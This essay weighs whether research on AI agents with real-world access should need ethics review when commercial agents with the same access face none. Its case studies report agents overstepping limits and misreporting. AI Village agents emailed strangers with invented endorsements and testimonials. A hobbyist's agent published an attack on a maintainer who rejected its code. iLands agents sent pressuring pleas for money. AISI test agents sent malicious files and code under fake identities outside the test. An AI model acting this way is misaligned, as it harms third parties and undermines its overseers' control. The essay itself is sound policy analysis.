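# Should research on AI agents need ethics review when commercial agents with the same access do not?

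## What does the objection say, and what does ethics review require?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Companies now sell agents that shop, browse and write messages for their customers. Hobbyists build their own from free software, and researchers put agents on live websites and give them real email accounts to study what they do. Ethics review requires an independent committee to approve a study before it starts, and universities have long required it for research on people. Some people propose requiring it for experiments that give an agent money, web access or a way to contact people. The objection is that a company can release an agent with the same access, and a hobbyist can run one at home, without asking any committee.

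### Agents, access and operators

In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) distinguish agents from chatbots. A chatbot responds to a prompt with text and waits, whereas an agent receives a goal and the model determines the steps, calling on other software and retaining information between sessions. In their example, an agent arranges a trip by comparing prices on booking sites and paying with stored card details. Whether an agent pauses for approval before each action or runs the whole job unsupervised is a design choice.

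"Real-world access" means an agent's ability to spend money, use live websites or contact people. These abilities differ in how much they can affect third parties, meaning people who don't run or use the agent and haven't signed up for a study. Browsing can be nearly harmless. *Odysseys* (2026) tests web agents on the live internet with tasks that involve searching and comparing but avoid purchases and submitted forms. Payment access can affect third parties more, because a merchant has to fill the order or sort out the mistake. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, available to shoppers since April 2025, buys from other companies' websites on a customer's behalf.

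Messaging reaches strangers most directly. The nonprofit Sage runs AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals. It gave each agent a Google Workspace account to see how well agents handle real tasks such as running a shop. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the agents then emailed people with no human checking the messages. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, also noted that an agent with a browser can register for a free webmail account. This matters for any rule about access, because browsing access may then include messaging access even if the operator didn't intend it. Consumer agents raise a related problem. A user who gives an agent access to an inbox also exposes everyone whose messages are in it, and Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* points out that none of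 those people agreed to this.

The three kinds of agent differ in their purpose and in who runs them. A research agent is an agent that someone runs mainly to learn something and report it to others. A commercial agent is a product, or part of one, and serves the purposes of a customer or company. A hobbyist agent belongs to a private person who built it, usually from open-source software and a paid model.

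Research agents and commercial agents may run on identical software. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, spread quickly among ordinary users. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw with most of its default settings and a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to test whether an agent could publish an iPhone app. A hobbyist could have run nearly the same setup, but theirs was research because they aimed to find out what agents can do and publish the answer. They make a similar distinction when they discuss Anthropic's use of agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser. Because the main goal there was to ship fixes, they would count it as an evaluation only if someone had systematically and publicly documented the agent's role.

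But the purpose test is hard to apply in borderline cases. Fast Company reported that an agent built by Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, emailed a scholar about the scholar's recent paper. Yue wrote the agent in 306 lines of code, with web access and a limited credit balance. He described it as an experiment, but whether it was research or a hobby depends on what he meant to do with the results.

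### What an ethics committee does

In the United States, the ethics review committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Other countries use other names for the same institution, such as research ethics board or, in Australia, human research ethics committee, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics*. American boards follow the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Its current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*.

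A board must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but takes no other part in the review. Most proposals that need the full board go to a meeting, where a majority of those present must approve. For low-risk studies on a published list, the chair or an experienced reviewer can approve a study alone but not refuse it.

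Before approving, the members have to satisfy themselves on several points:

- The design exposes subjects to no unnecessary risk.
- The remaining risks are reasonable, given any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
- The researchers choose their subjects fairly.
- Subjects give informed consent, unless the board waives it.
- The researchers protect privacy and, where appropriate, watch the incoming data for signs of harm.

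Members of a review board should not weigh the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board should therefore not reject an agent study on the ground that its published findings might eventually change public policy for the worse.

The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. It can also suspend or end its approval if the researchers don't follow its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve a study without the board's approval.

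Some agent research already goes through this process without much difficulty. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), AI agents designed and ran psychology experiments on people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. An Australian committee approved the work, and a human then manually launched the first study, which had 288 participants. The existing rule fits much less well when an agent finds people on the open web, because they have not signed up to take part in studies as Prolific participants have.

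### Whom the Common Rule binds, and for what

The Common Rule applies to human-subjects research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. In practice it mainly binds institutions that take federal research money. A company that tests an agent at its own expense usually falls outside it, as does a hobbyist. Researchers elsewhere may have no review board. For example, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied more than a hundred people in a simulated day with an AI assistant, and reports that its researchers had no access to a board. The participants consented, and the simulation touched no real accounts.

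The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning findings intended to apply beyond the people studied. Testing and evaluation can qualify. *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (Coleman, 2019) criticizes this definition as ambiguous and ethically irrelevant, but it is still in force. The same email from the same agent can count as research or not, depending on what the sender hoped to learn.

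Three further terms decide how heavy the review is.

*Minimal risk* means that the harm or discomfort the researchers expect is no more likely or severe than what people face in daily life or in a routine examination.

*Exempt* research involves human subjects but falls into a listed category that frees it from most of the rule's requirements. Many surveys and interviews qualify. So do "benign behavioral interventions" such as an online game, but the adult taking part must agree beforehand, which rules out an unannounced email. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), which tested AI browser assistants on the researchers' own personal accounts, reports that their board granted an exemption because the work involved no human subjects. Strictly, the rule does not apply at all to such work.

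A *waiver of consent* lets researchers study people without asking their permission. The board must find that the risk is minimal, that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Studies using identifiable data must meet an extra condition, and researchers should inform subjects afterwards where appropriate. A study of how people respond to unannounced messages from agents would probably need this waiver.

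People disagree about whether a stranger who gets an email from an agent counts as a human subject. Communication is a form of "interaction" under the rule, but the investigator must also obtain and use information about the person, and someone studying only the agent can deny doing so. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the University of Zurich had approved a study in which its team posted AI-generated messages to unknowing Reddit users. In that case, however, the team wanted to measure the users' reactions.

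### The proposal

Under the proposal, any study that let an agent spend money, use live websites or contact people would need a committee's approval before it began, whether or not anyone the agent reached met the definition of a human subject. This would change current practice, because a board's standard questions concern risks to subjects, and its members have little left to ask once they decide that a study has no human subjects.

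There is a decent reason to make access the trigger for review, which is that granting it may be the last decision a person makes that a committee could examine. Under the present rule, researchers who start without human subjects must get approval if they later propose to involve some. But an agent may involve people without anyone having proposed it. AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith conceded that the project had not really grappled with unsolicited email until its agents were already sending it.

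The closest existing practice to ethics review is at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. After some of its test agents acted against outsiders, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) announced that staff would have to justify internet access, which had been the default. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests to enable internet access. Both measures are internal and involve no independent committee. The idea has made less progress elsewhere. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) recommended principles from medical ethics as a framework for governing agents, but Kapoor and colleagues' six recommendations for tests in live settings, which include dry runs and real-time monitoring, do not include ethics review.

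### Three versions of the objection

"Companies do it without review" can support at least three different arguments, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing. The consistency version is about fairness between like cases:

1. Activities that put third parties at like risk deserve like scrutiny.
2. A research agent puts third parties at about the same risk as a commercial or hobbyist agent with the same real-world access.
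3. Commercial and hobbyist agents need no ethics review, and the proposal would leave it that way.
4. Therefore the proposal treats like cases differently without justification.

The objection depends mainly on the premise that activities with like risk should get like scrutiny. This premise implies that only risk can justify a stricter rule, not the purpose of the activity or the consent of those affected. Defenders of research exceptionalism, the practice of regulating research more strictly than other activities of similar risk, deny this. The objection also depends on the claim that the risks are in fact alike, but that claim can be tested against the record of incidents.

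Even if every premise of the consistency version holds, someone can accept its conclusion and want more review of commercial agents rather than less review of research. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, makes a closely related argument about regulated academic research and unregulated corporate or police trials. He finds no meaningful difference that would justify the gap in regulation, and he wants to harmonize the ethical demands so that the public gets due protection in the unregulated trials as well.

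The futility version is about numbers:

1. The purpose of the proposal is to protect third parties from agents with real-world access.
2. A rule protects third parties only in proportion to the share of such agents that it covers.
3. Research agents are a very small share.
4. Therefore the proposal would protect hardly anyone and is not worth the trouble.

Research agents probably are a small share of all agents. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, reports that 2.6 million agents were registered on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Even if only one in a hundred of those registrations represented a working agent, there would be 26,000, compared with the ten open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail in a survey they call incomplete. The futility version of the objection also assumes that protection is proportional to the share of agents reviewed,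 and this assumption is weaker. The share reviewed is a poor measure of protection if research agents are individually much more dangerous than the average commercial agent, or if the way researchers run their agents influences how everyone else runs theirs.

The counterproductive version goes further and claims that review does damage:

1. Mandatory review delays some studies of agents and prevents others.
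2. Some of those studies would have produced warnings that help protect third parties from agents of every kind.
3. Companies and hobbyists keep deploying agents in the meantime.
4. The protection lost with those warnings is greater than the protection that review provides.
5. Therefore reviewing research alone leaves third parties worse off than reviewing nothing.

The app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues is a fair example of such a warning. Their agent got an app into Apple's store with one avoidable human intervention, and the team told Apple four weeks before going public because store operators may soon face agent-made submissions in bulk. But one useful study does not show that review loses more protection than it gains, which the whole version of the objection must assume. This is hard to show because the lost protection consists of warnings that nobody ever received. Regulatory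 arbitrage, meaning relabeling an activity so that a weaker rule applies, would add to the losses if researchers began to call their studies product trials.

These three arguments are independent. If a defender of review proves that researchers owe strangers more than companies do, the consistency version fails. The futility version still stands because review covers the same small share of agents, and the counterproductive version still stands because warnings are delayed just as long. If research agents were half of all agents, the futility version would fail, but the unequal treatment would still need a reason and more studies would probably be lost. If boards could answer within an hour, at no cost, and never stopped a useful study, only the counterproductive version would be weakened, because its first premise would be false.

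They can still reinforce each other. If the futility version is right that review protects almost nobody, even a small loss of warnings would make review harmful on balance.

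## What have research, commercial and hobbyist agents done to strangers?

The consistency version of the objection holds only if a research agent puts third parties at about the same risk as a commercial or hobbyist agent with the same access. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 provide a first check. AI Village and a British government test involved research agents, "MJ Rathbun" was a hobbyist's agent, and iLands is a commercial platform. In all four, agents imposed on people who had never agreed to deal with them.

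### AI Village

Sage has run the AI Village agents every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and the staff give the group a new goal every week or few weeks. They seldom step in, to see what the agents do on their own. In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith mentions perhaps one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. The project aims to learn how agents behave and to publish what it finds, so these are research agents even though a nonprofit runs them rather than a university.

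For a time in autumn 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as possible. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, built a web tool that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and the Claude agents emailed charities and other NGOs to promote it. While pursuing another goal, they emailed game journalists and podcast hosts to promote a daily puzzle game. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 of these emails in two weeks, and most of the emails contained false statements.

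Many of the falsehoods came from one exchange. Heifer International, the only NGO to answer, turned the agents down twice, through two representatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents began citing this endorsement to other organisations, and after tens of emails Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The puzzle emails included made-up teacher testimonials and user numbers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same goals, wrote seven emails, all truthful.

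The staff found no stated plan to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning about these emails. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both Heifer's refusal and the supposed endorsement, and the agent apparently never noticed the conflict. A false claim is just as misleading to a charity deciding whether to trust the email, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

The agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Willison quoted an earlier version of the project's post, which said the agents "sent" about 300 emails. The post now says they "attempted to send" them. Counting delivered emails leaves out the harm to Heifer, whose name the agents used for an endorsement it had refused to give.

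In summer 2025 the AI Village agents designed their own experiment and recruited 39 human participants. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's own review of its year, that staff intervened so that the agents would not unintentionally mislead participants about payment or ethics board approval. The review does not mention an ethics board anywhere else.

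The project became notorious for emails sent at Christmas, when the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change and sent him six paragraphs of praise. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum that day. Willison reconstructed the sequence from the project's public logs. The agent concluded that it had succeeded because the number of messages in its Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, without considering whether Pike wanted the email.

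Pike posted a reply saying he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. The email had ended with a notice that the sender was an AI system and that the project publishes all conversations with it by default, so anything Pike wrote back would probably become public.

Willison thought the project's November post missed the point by presenting the agents' false claims as a curiosity, since everyone expects agents to make mistakes. The lack of human review troubled him more, because he believed only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked that the messages were signed "Claude Opus 4.5", since some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

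Binksmith answered that the team had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. He expected that the messages had wasted very little of anyone's time, but he accepted that the team should probably have acted while the agents were pursuing the poverty goal. This concession is fair, because the staff had published an account of the autumn emails more than a month before Christmas and still gave the agents a goal that was likely to lead them to write to strangers.

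By mid-2026, a stronger rule required agents to get staff approval for the recipient and content before contacting a real person or posting on a site meant for humans. According to Binksmith, the test for approval is whether the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. The team adopted the system after seeing that agents overestimated that value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first are exempt. The rule still depends on the agents obeying it, because they keep their email accounts and browsers, and after a refusal the system only tells them not to go ahead.

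This is a kind of prior review, though staff rather than an independent committee carry it out, and they check single messages rather than a whole study. It was narrow enough that the agents kept running and the project kept publishing. Some of the earlier contact had been welcome. Tekofsky counts 23 people who came to an event the agents had organised in a San Francisco park, and 98 who subscribed to one agent's newsletter.

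### MJ Rathbun

Matplotlib is a widely used open-source library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Volunteers maintain it and decide which proposed code changes to accept. In February 2026 an account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small speed improvement, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the task was open only to human contributors. Shambaugh had set it aside for beginners to learn from.

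In response, the agent researched Shambaugh and published a roughly 1,100-word attack on him on its blog, then linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the account was evidently running on OpenClaw, the same open-source framework that Kapoor and colleagues used for their app experiment.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, and Shambaugh quotes the statement at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had wanted an autonomous coder that would find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had privately thought of the project as "a kind of social experiment". The operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. According to the statement, the operator did not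 order the hit piece or read it before it was published. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

The agent also had a personality file in plain English that described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The file invited the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written some of the lines itself. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was so tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training.

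It is still uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He based this partly on a record of the account's activity, in which the attack came eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work at regular intervals, day and night. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, since, as Shambaugh acknowledges, the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point in those 59 hours.

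This uncertainty matters more for ethics review than for Shambaugh's reputation. A committee reviewing the project beforehand could have seen that the agent had a combative personality, a blog and almost no supervision, and asked what would happen when somebody rejected its code. But it would not have known about any private instruction the operator gave later.

The attack did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is his impression and not a survey, but it fits his explanation that readers can't check every claim they come across. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the story containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew it. MJ Rathbun did not produce those quotations, but Shambaugh would hardly have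 been misquoted without its attack. He thought he was unusually well prepared because he already understood such agents and had time to spend hours drafting his own account the same day.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. In that time the agent published an apology, left the original post up and kept proposing code to other projects. It stopped only after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh called the operator's own apology half-hearted.

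The hobbyist label fits this case better than the research label. The phrase "social experiment" suggests research, and the agent blogged about its work on the operator's orders, but the operator said the blog was there to save reading the agent's messages and described no findings that anyone planned to report. A rule based on purpose would be hard to apply here, because all the evidence about the purpose comes from an anonymous statement the operator made after the harm.

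### iLands

The commercial example is less dramatic, but probably closer to what most people will encounter. iLands calls itself a "user-generated agent network". According to Kgomo's summary of its documentation in *When the Senders Are Machines*, its agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people, depending on which capabilities and permissions are switched on.

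In late August 2026 the founder of DB Pro, a database tool, mentioned the product in a long thread on the forum Hacker News. Two agents found the comment, read the product's website, found the founder's address and wrote to him. One, from iLands, offered to research his competitors for $20 within 48 hours. The other, representing a different service called Organ, offered marketing help. Both said they were AI.

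Kgomo, who had a publishing tool called Caveat, received a similar pitch on 8 September. An iLands agent named Christopher argued that Caveat's real competitor was not the one its marketing implied, and offered to write a memo about it for a fee. The pitch was polite. Christopher disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer."

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that other iLands agents sent begging emails to the newsroom of Futurism, a technology site, which received more than a dozen in six weeks. Many asked for payment for writing articles, and others offered a fact-checking service or the chance to name a street. One agent, "Yun", wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. It said that every action drained its budget, so it needed to find work to survive. Its profile picture appeared to show a child.

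Yun's plea might describe how the platform really works, repeat what somebody told the agent to write, or be made up, like the AI Village testimonials. Kgomo argues more generally that a reader can't tell from an email claiming distress whether it reflects the system's condition or its operator's instructions. Either way, the recipient is under emotional pressure to pay.

The messages took up these recipients' attention, but none of them reports losing money. Kgomo argues that good pitches may take more attention than bad ones. He can dismiss a generic advertisement after half a sentence, but he has to think about whether a specific criticism of his own product is right. If enough senders wrote pitches that good, he couldn't give each one even a moment.

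He also could not tell whether a person had approved the message, or who would take responsibility if he replied. Pike could find out within a day which organisation had emailed him and why. Christopher's disclosure was just as prompt but much less useful, because the label "AI agent on iLands" identifies the sender's platform but not the person who gave the agent its task, if there was one.

### The AI Security Institute's test

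In the most serious case, some agents acted against people and organisations outside a test that AISI ran between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI was testing seven models' hacking abilities on simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

An agent tried to introduce malicious code into a real open-source project maintained by volunteers, and sent people messages and harmful files. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several instances only human vigilance had prevented it.

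AISI discovered the incident when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI published its account on 4 August, as Cyber Daily reported. By then, AISI had told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached.

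AISI does not mention an ethics committee in its account. It says it had decided that the risk of open internet access was acceptable for older models, and admits it "did not revisit" that decision quickly enough as models improved. A review board's one-time approval could become outdated in the same way.

Besides requiring staff to justify internet access, AISI promised finer network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies that made the models conceded less. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that safe evaluation needs "a broader conversation", and OpenAI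 as saying that the test conditions bore little resemblance to ordinary use.

### The four cases side by side

| | AI Village | MJ Rathbun | iLands | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sage, a nonprofit | An anonymous individual | A commercial platform; the person behind each agent is unclear | A British government institute |
| Purpose | Learn how agents handle open-ended goals | Fix scientific software, as a private "social experiment" | Sell services or ask for money | Measure models' hacking ability |
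| Did the agent disclose that it was an AI? | Yes to Pike; unclear for the autumn emails | It appeared openly as an OpenClaw agent but did not name its operator | Yes, in the emails that recipients described | No, it used fake identities |
| Prior review | No mention of any for the emails; staff approval came later | No mention of any; the operator says they did not read the post | Unclear | An older internal risk judgment; no mention of a committee |
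| Harm | Unwanted email, false claims about Heifer | A public attack on a named volunteer | Unwanted email, emotional pressure to pay | Attempted deception and malicious files; no known damage |
| Who answered for it | Binksmith, publicly | The operator, anonymously, six days later | Unclear | AISI, publicly, a week after discovery |
| What changed | A ban on unsolicited email, then approval of each message | The operator shut the agent down | Unclear | Tighter internet access, live monitoring, an audit of past tests |
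| Main accounts | AI Village, Willison | Shambaugh | Tangermann, Kgomo | AISI |

The labels "research", "commercial" and "hobbyist" predict harm poorly. AI Village's autumn emails and the iLands pitches were nearly the same for recipients, who got unsolicited messages from an agent promoting something it had made. The research emails may well have been worse, because they contained fictitious endorsements. MJ Rathbun, a hobby project, and the AISI agent, a government test, each pressured a volunteer to accept code, although only the AISI agent's code was malicious. These cases support the objection's claim that purpose alone does not make an agent safer or more dangerous to outsiders.

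The AISI case also complicates that claim. The consistency argument is about agents with the same real-world access, but AISI's agents, unlike ordinary customers', ran on models with their cyber filters switched off. AISI says nobody can buy the models in that configuration. Researchers sometimes remove safeguards to see the worst a model can do, and such a study is riskier than a product with the same web access. Most agent research isn't like this. AI Village ran the same models the public uses, and there is no sign that MJ Rathbun's operator had disabled anything before the agent attacked a volunteer. A defender of review could reasonably ask for more scrutiny of tests with the safeguards off, but the AISI case gives little reason to extend that scrutiny to every agent with web access.

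These cases don't show whether ethics review would have prevented the harm. There is no sign of an independent committee in any of them, but a review may have taken place without being reported, especially for iLands, about which little is public. Even if all four went unreviewed, a fair test would compare them with similar projects that a committee had approved, to see whether those projects' agents behaved better.

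These cases also don't show how often agents cause harm, and the futility version depends on how much of the total harm comes from research. AISI does give figures, but only for a single hacking exercise. Its agents acted outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five. Filters were off, and in some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The one-in-five rate therefore isn't a reliable estimate for shopping assistants, or even for other research.

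We can't calculate rates for the remaining cases because there is no usable total to divide by. Futurism's dozen emails came to one newsroom, and Kgomo points out that a claim about scale would need delivery records over a defined period. MJ Rathbun is one of an unknown number of hobbyist agents, most of which presumably never attack anyone.

Publicity also distorts the sample. Pike is famous, Shambaugh writes a blog and Futurism is a news site, so their complaints spread, whereas a shop owner who deletes a strange email leaves no record. Research probably looks worse in this sample than it should, because researchers publish their failures. AI Village put its logs online, which let Willison trace an email to the minute, and AISI reported on itself. iLands' recipients, by contrast, had only the messages in their inboxes.

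Other incidents would change the balance of any such list. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into it, and *Human Resources Director* reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, which were in internal testing. OpenAI was doing research on models that it sells or may sell. In September the security writer Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent had measured which mail providers would accept its messages and examined a marketplace where agents do tasks for pay, and it offered a full ledger of its results, including its errors. It could be counted as doing research, looking for work or carrying out somebody's hobby.

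## How much oversight does each kind of agent get now?

Companies release agents without asking an ethics committee, but their products face other checks, some of them strict. A lot of research on agents never goes before a committee either. The objection rests on the assumption that committees examine research and nobody examines products, which is only partly true.

### Checks on commercial agents

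Agents that make purchases face the most checks. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a payment service for its personal AI agents, called "dots". According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agents never see the customer's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint or Face ID. These checks may not last, because OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time.

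Card companies add their own controls. Visa and OpenAI announced in June that users would be able to cap an agent's spending, restrict it to certain merchants and decide when it needs approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments), according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that each agent would also get its own card credentials. Other companies sell similar access. The payments company MoonPay has a wallet called PayBox that users plug into Claude or ChatGPT to book flights and restaurants or shop on Amazon (Fortune, 2026).

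Most of these controls protect the customer. A spending cap limits what the customer can lose, but it doesn't protect a restaurant that holds a table because an agent booked it by mistake. Merchants have to protect themselves. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that merchants' fraud filters may still block payments from agents, and *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that each retailer is deciding whether and how to let agents in.

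The rules for browsing are weaker because websites can't easily apply them to an agent that looks like a human visitor. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found an explicit statement that the developer's crawlers respect robots.txt for only six of them. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. One company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past systems meant to block bots.

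Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is doing what a human assistant would do, so the restrictions on crawlers shouldn't apply. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent lets sites verify its identity by attaching a cryptographic signature to each request, which they can check against a published key. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did this.

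Messaging has no equivalent of a card network. Email providers filter spam and can close accounts, but people who receive an agent's messages otherwise depend mostly on the developer's and operator's own rules for protection. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave this disclosure to the customer.

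Developers also have usage policies for their products and can suspend customers who break them. The agreement is between the developer and the customer, so the policies help other people only if the developer finds out about a violation and decides to act.

Many of these checks apply to research and commercial agents alike. A researcher's agent that pays by card goes through the same fraud filters as a shopper's, and a site that blocks agents blocks both kinds. The app that Kapoor and colleagues' agent built needed Apple's approval, like any other app.

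### What developers disclose about safety testing

The AI Agent Index is the best available evidence on whether companies test their agents before selling them, though it measures only what they disclose. It covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms as they stood on 31 December 2025. For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, eight of them about safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, they found no public information for 135 of those 240 fields.

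The largest gaps are in the information an outsider would most want, such as the results of safety testing. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and could document it for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Among business platforms, 66% of safety fields were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Disclosure also varied widely by developer, from all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code to one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus.

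Only four agents had their own system card, a report in which the developer describes a system's abilities, tests and risks. They were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers of other agents often rely on tests of the underlying model. But a model that behaves well in conversation may still do harm once it has an inbox, a memory and permission to act, so developers learn little about risks to third parties by testing the model alone.

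Even a full system card covers only part of what an ethics committee would look at. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for compliance with its usage policies, resistance to users trying to bypass its safeguards, false statements, fairness, dangerous weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy. Few university boards could run these tests. No heading in the system card concerns unwanted contact with strangers, although the usage policy tests may partly cover it.

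A company with an empty field may still have tested carefully and kept the results private, or shown them only to business customers. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" where they saw no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The snapshot is nearly a year old and predates ChatGPT Wallet. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found a similar shortage of safety information the year before, but their inclusion criteria were broader, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure is improving.

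So the objection is right that companies release agents without independent approval, and for most of the agents in the index the public can't tell what checks the company did instead. This is weak support for exempting research from review, because if nobody outside a company knows how well it tested its agent, its example doesn't show that agents with real-world access are safe without review.

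### Prior review and later liability

Research and commercial agents are also overseen at different times. Ethics review is prior review, so the operator needs permission before acting. A company that sells an agent mostly faces later liability, which lets it act without permission but makes it answer afterwards for any harm or lawbreaking through lawsuits, regulators' penalties and refunds.

Holding operators liable after harm occurs places almost no burden on harmless projects. Nobody has to predict what an agent will do, because the court or card company can look at what it did. Operators also choose their own precautions, and they usually know more about the agent than any committee. But this works only if the person harmed can find out who the operator is, the harm is large and definite enough to be worth claiming for, and the operator can pay.

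An operator whose agent causes harm can expect to pay the cost of the harm or the operator's total wealth, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance that the victim identifies the operator and wins. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage, that chance is one in five, and the operator has $50,000. The expected payment is $10,000, or 1% of the damage, so an operator who cares only about money has little reason to be careful. If a large company causes the same damage and the victim is certain to win, the company can expect to pay the full $1 million.

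Liability works well for mistaken purchases because card records show who paid, the loss has a price, and the card network already has a procedure for disputes. It is less suited to unwanted emails. If an agent wastes two minutes of each of a thousand people's time, the total is more than 33 hours, but no single recipient has a claim worth making. Prior review could deal with such harm because a committee can add up small losses that nobody will sue over. Prior review also suits harm that money can't undo, such as malicious code that has already spread through other people's software.

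Prior review also has weaknesses. The committee has to foresee what will go wrong, which is difficult when an operator gives an agent little more than an open-ended goal. Each application also takes time, whether or not the study is dangerous. A committee could plausibly read the plans for a few dozen agent studies a year, but it could not examine in advance every task people give ChatGPT, which OpenAI reports has 1.2 billion weekly users. For products used on that scale, prior review would have to cover the product rather than each use.

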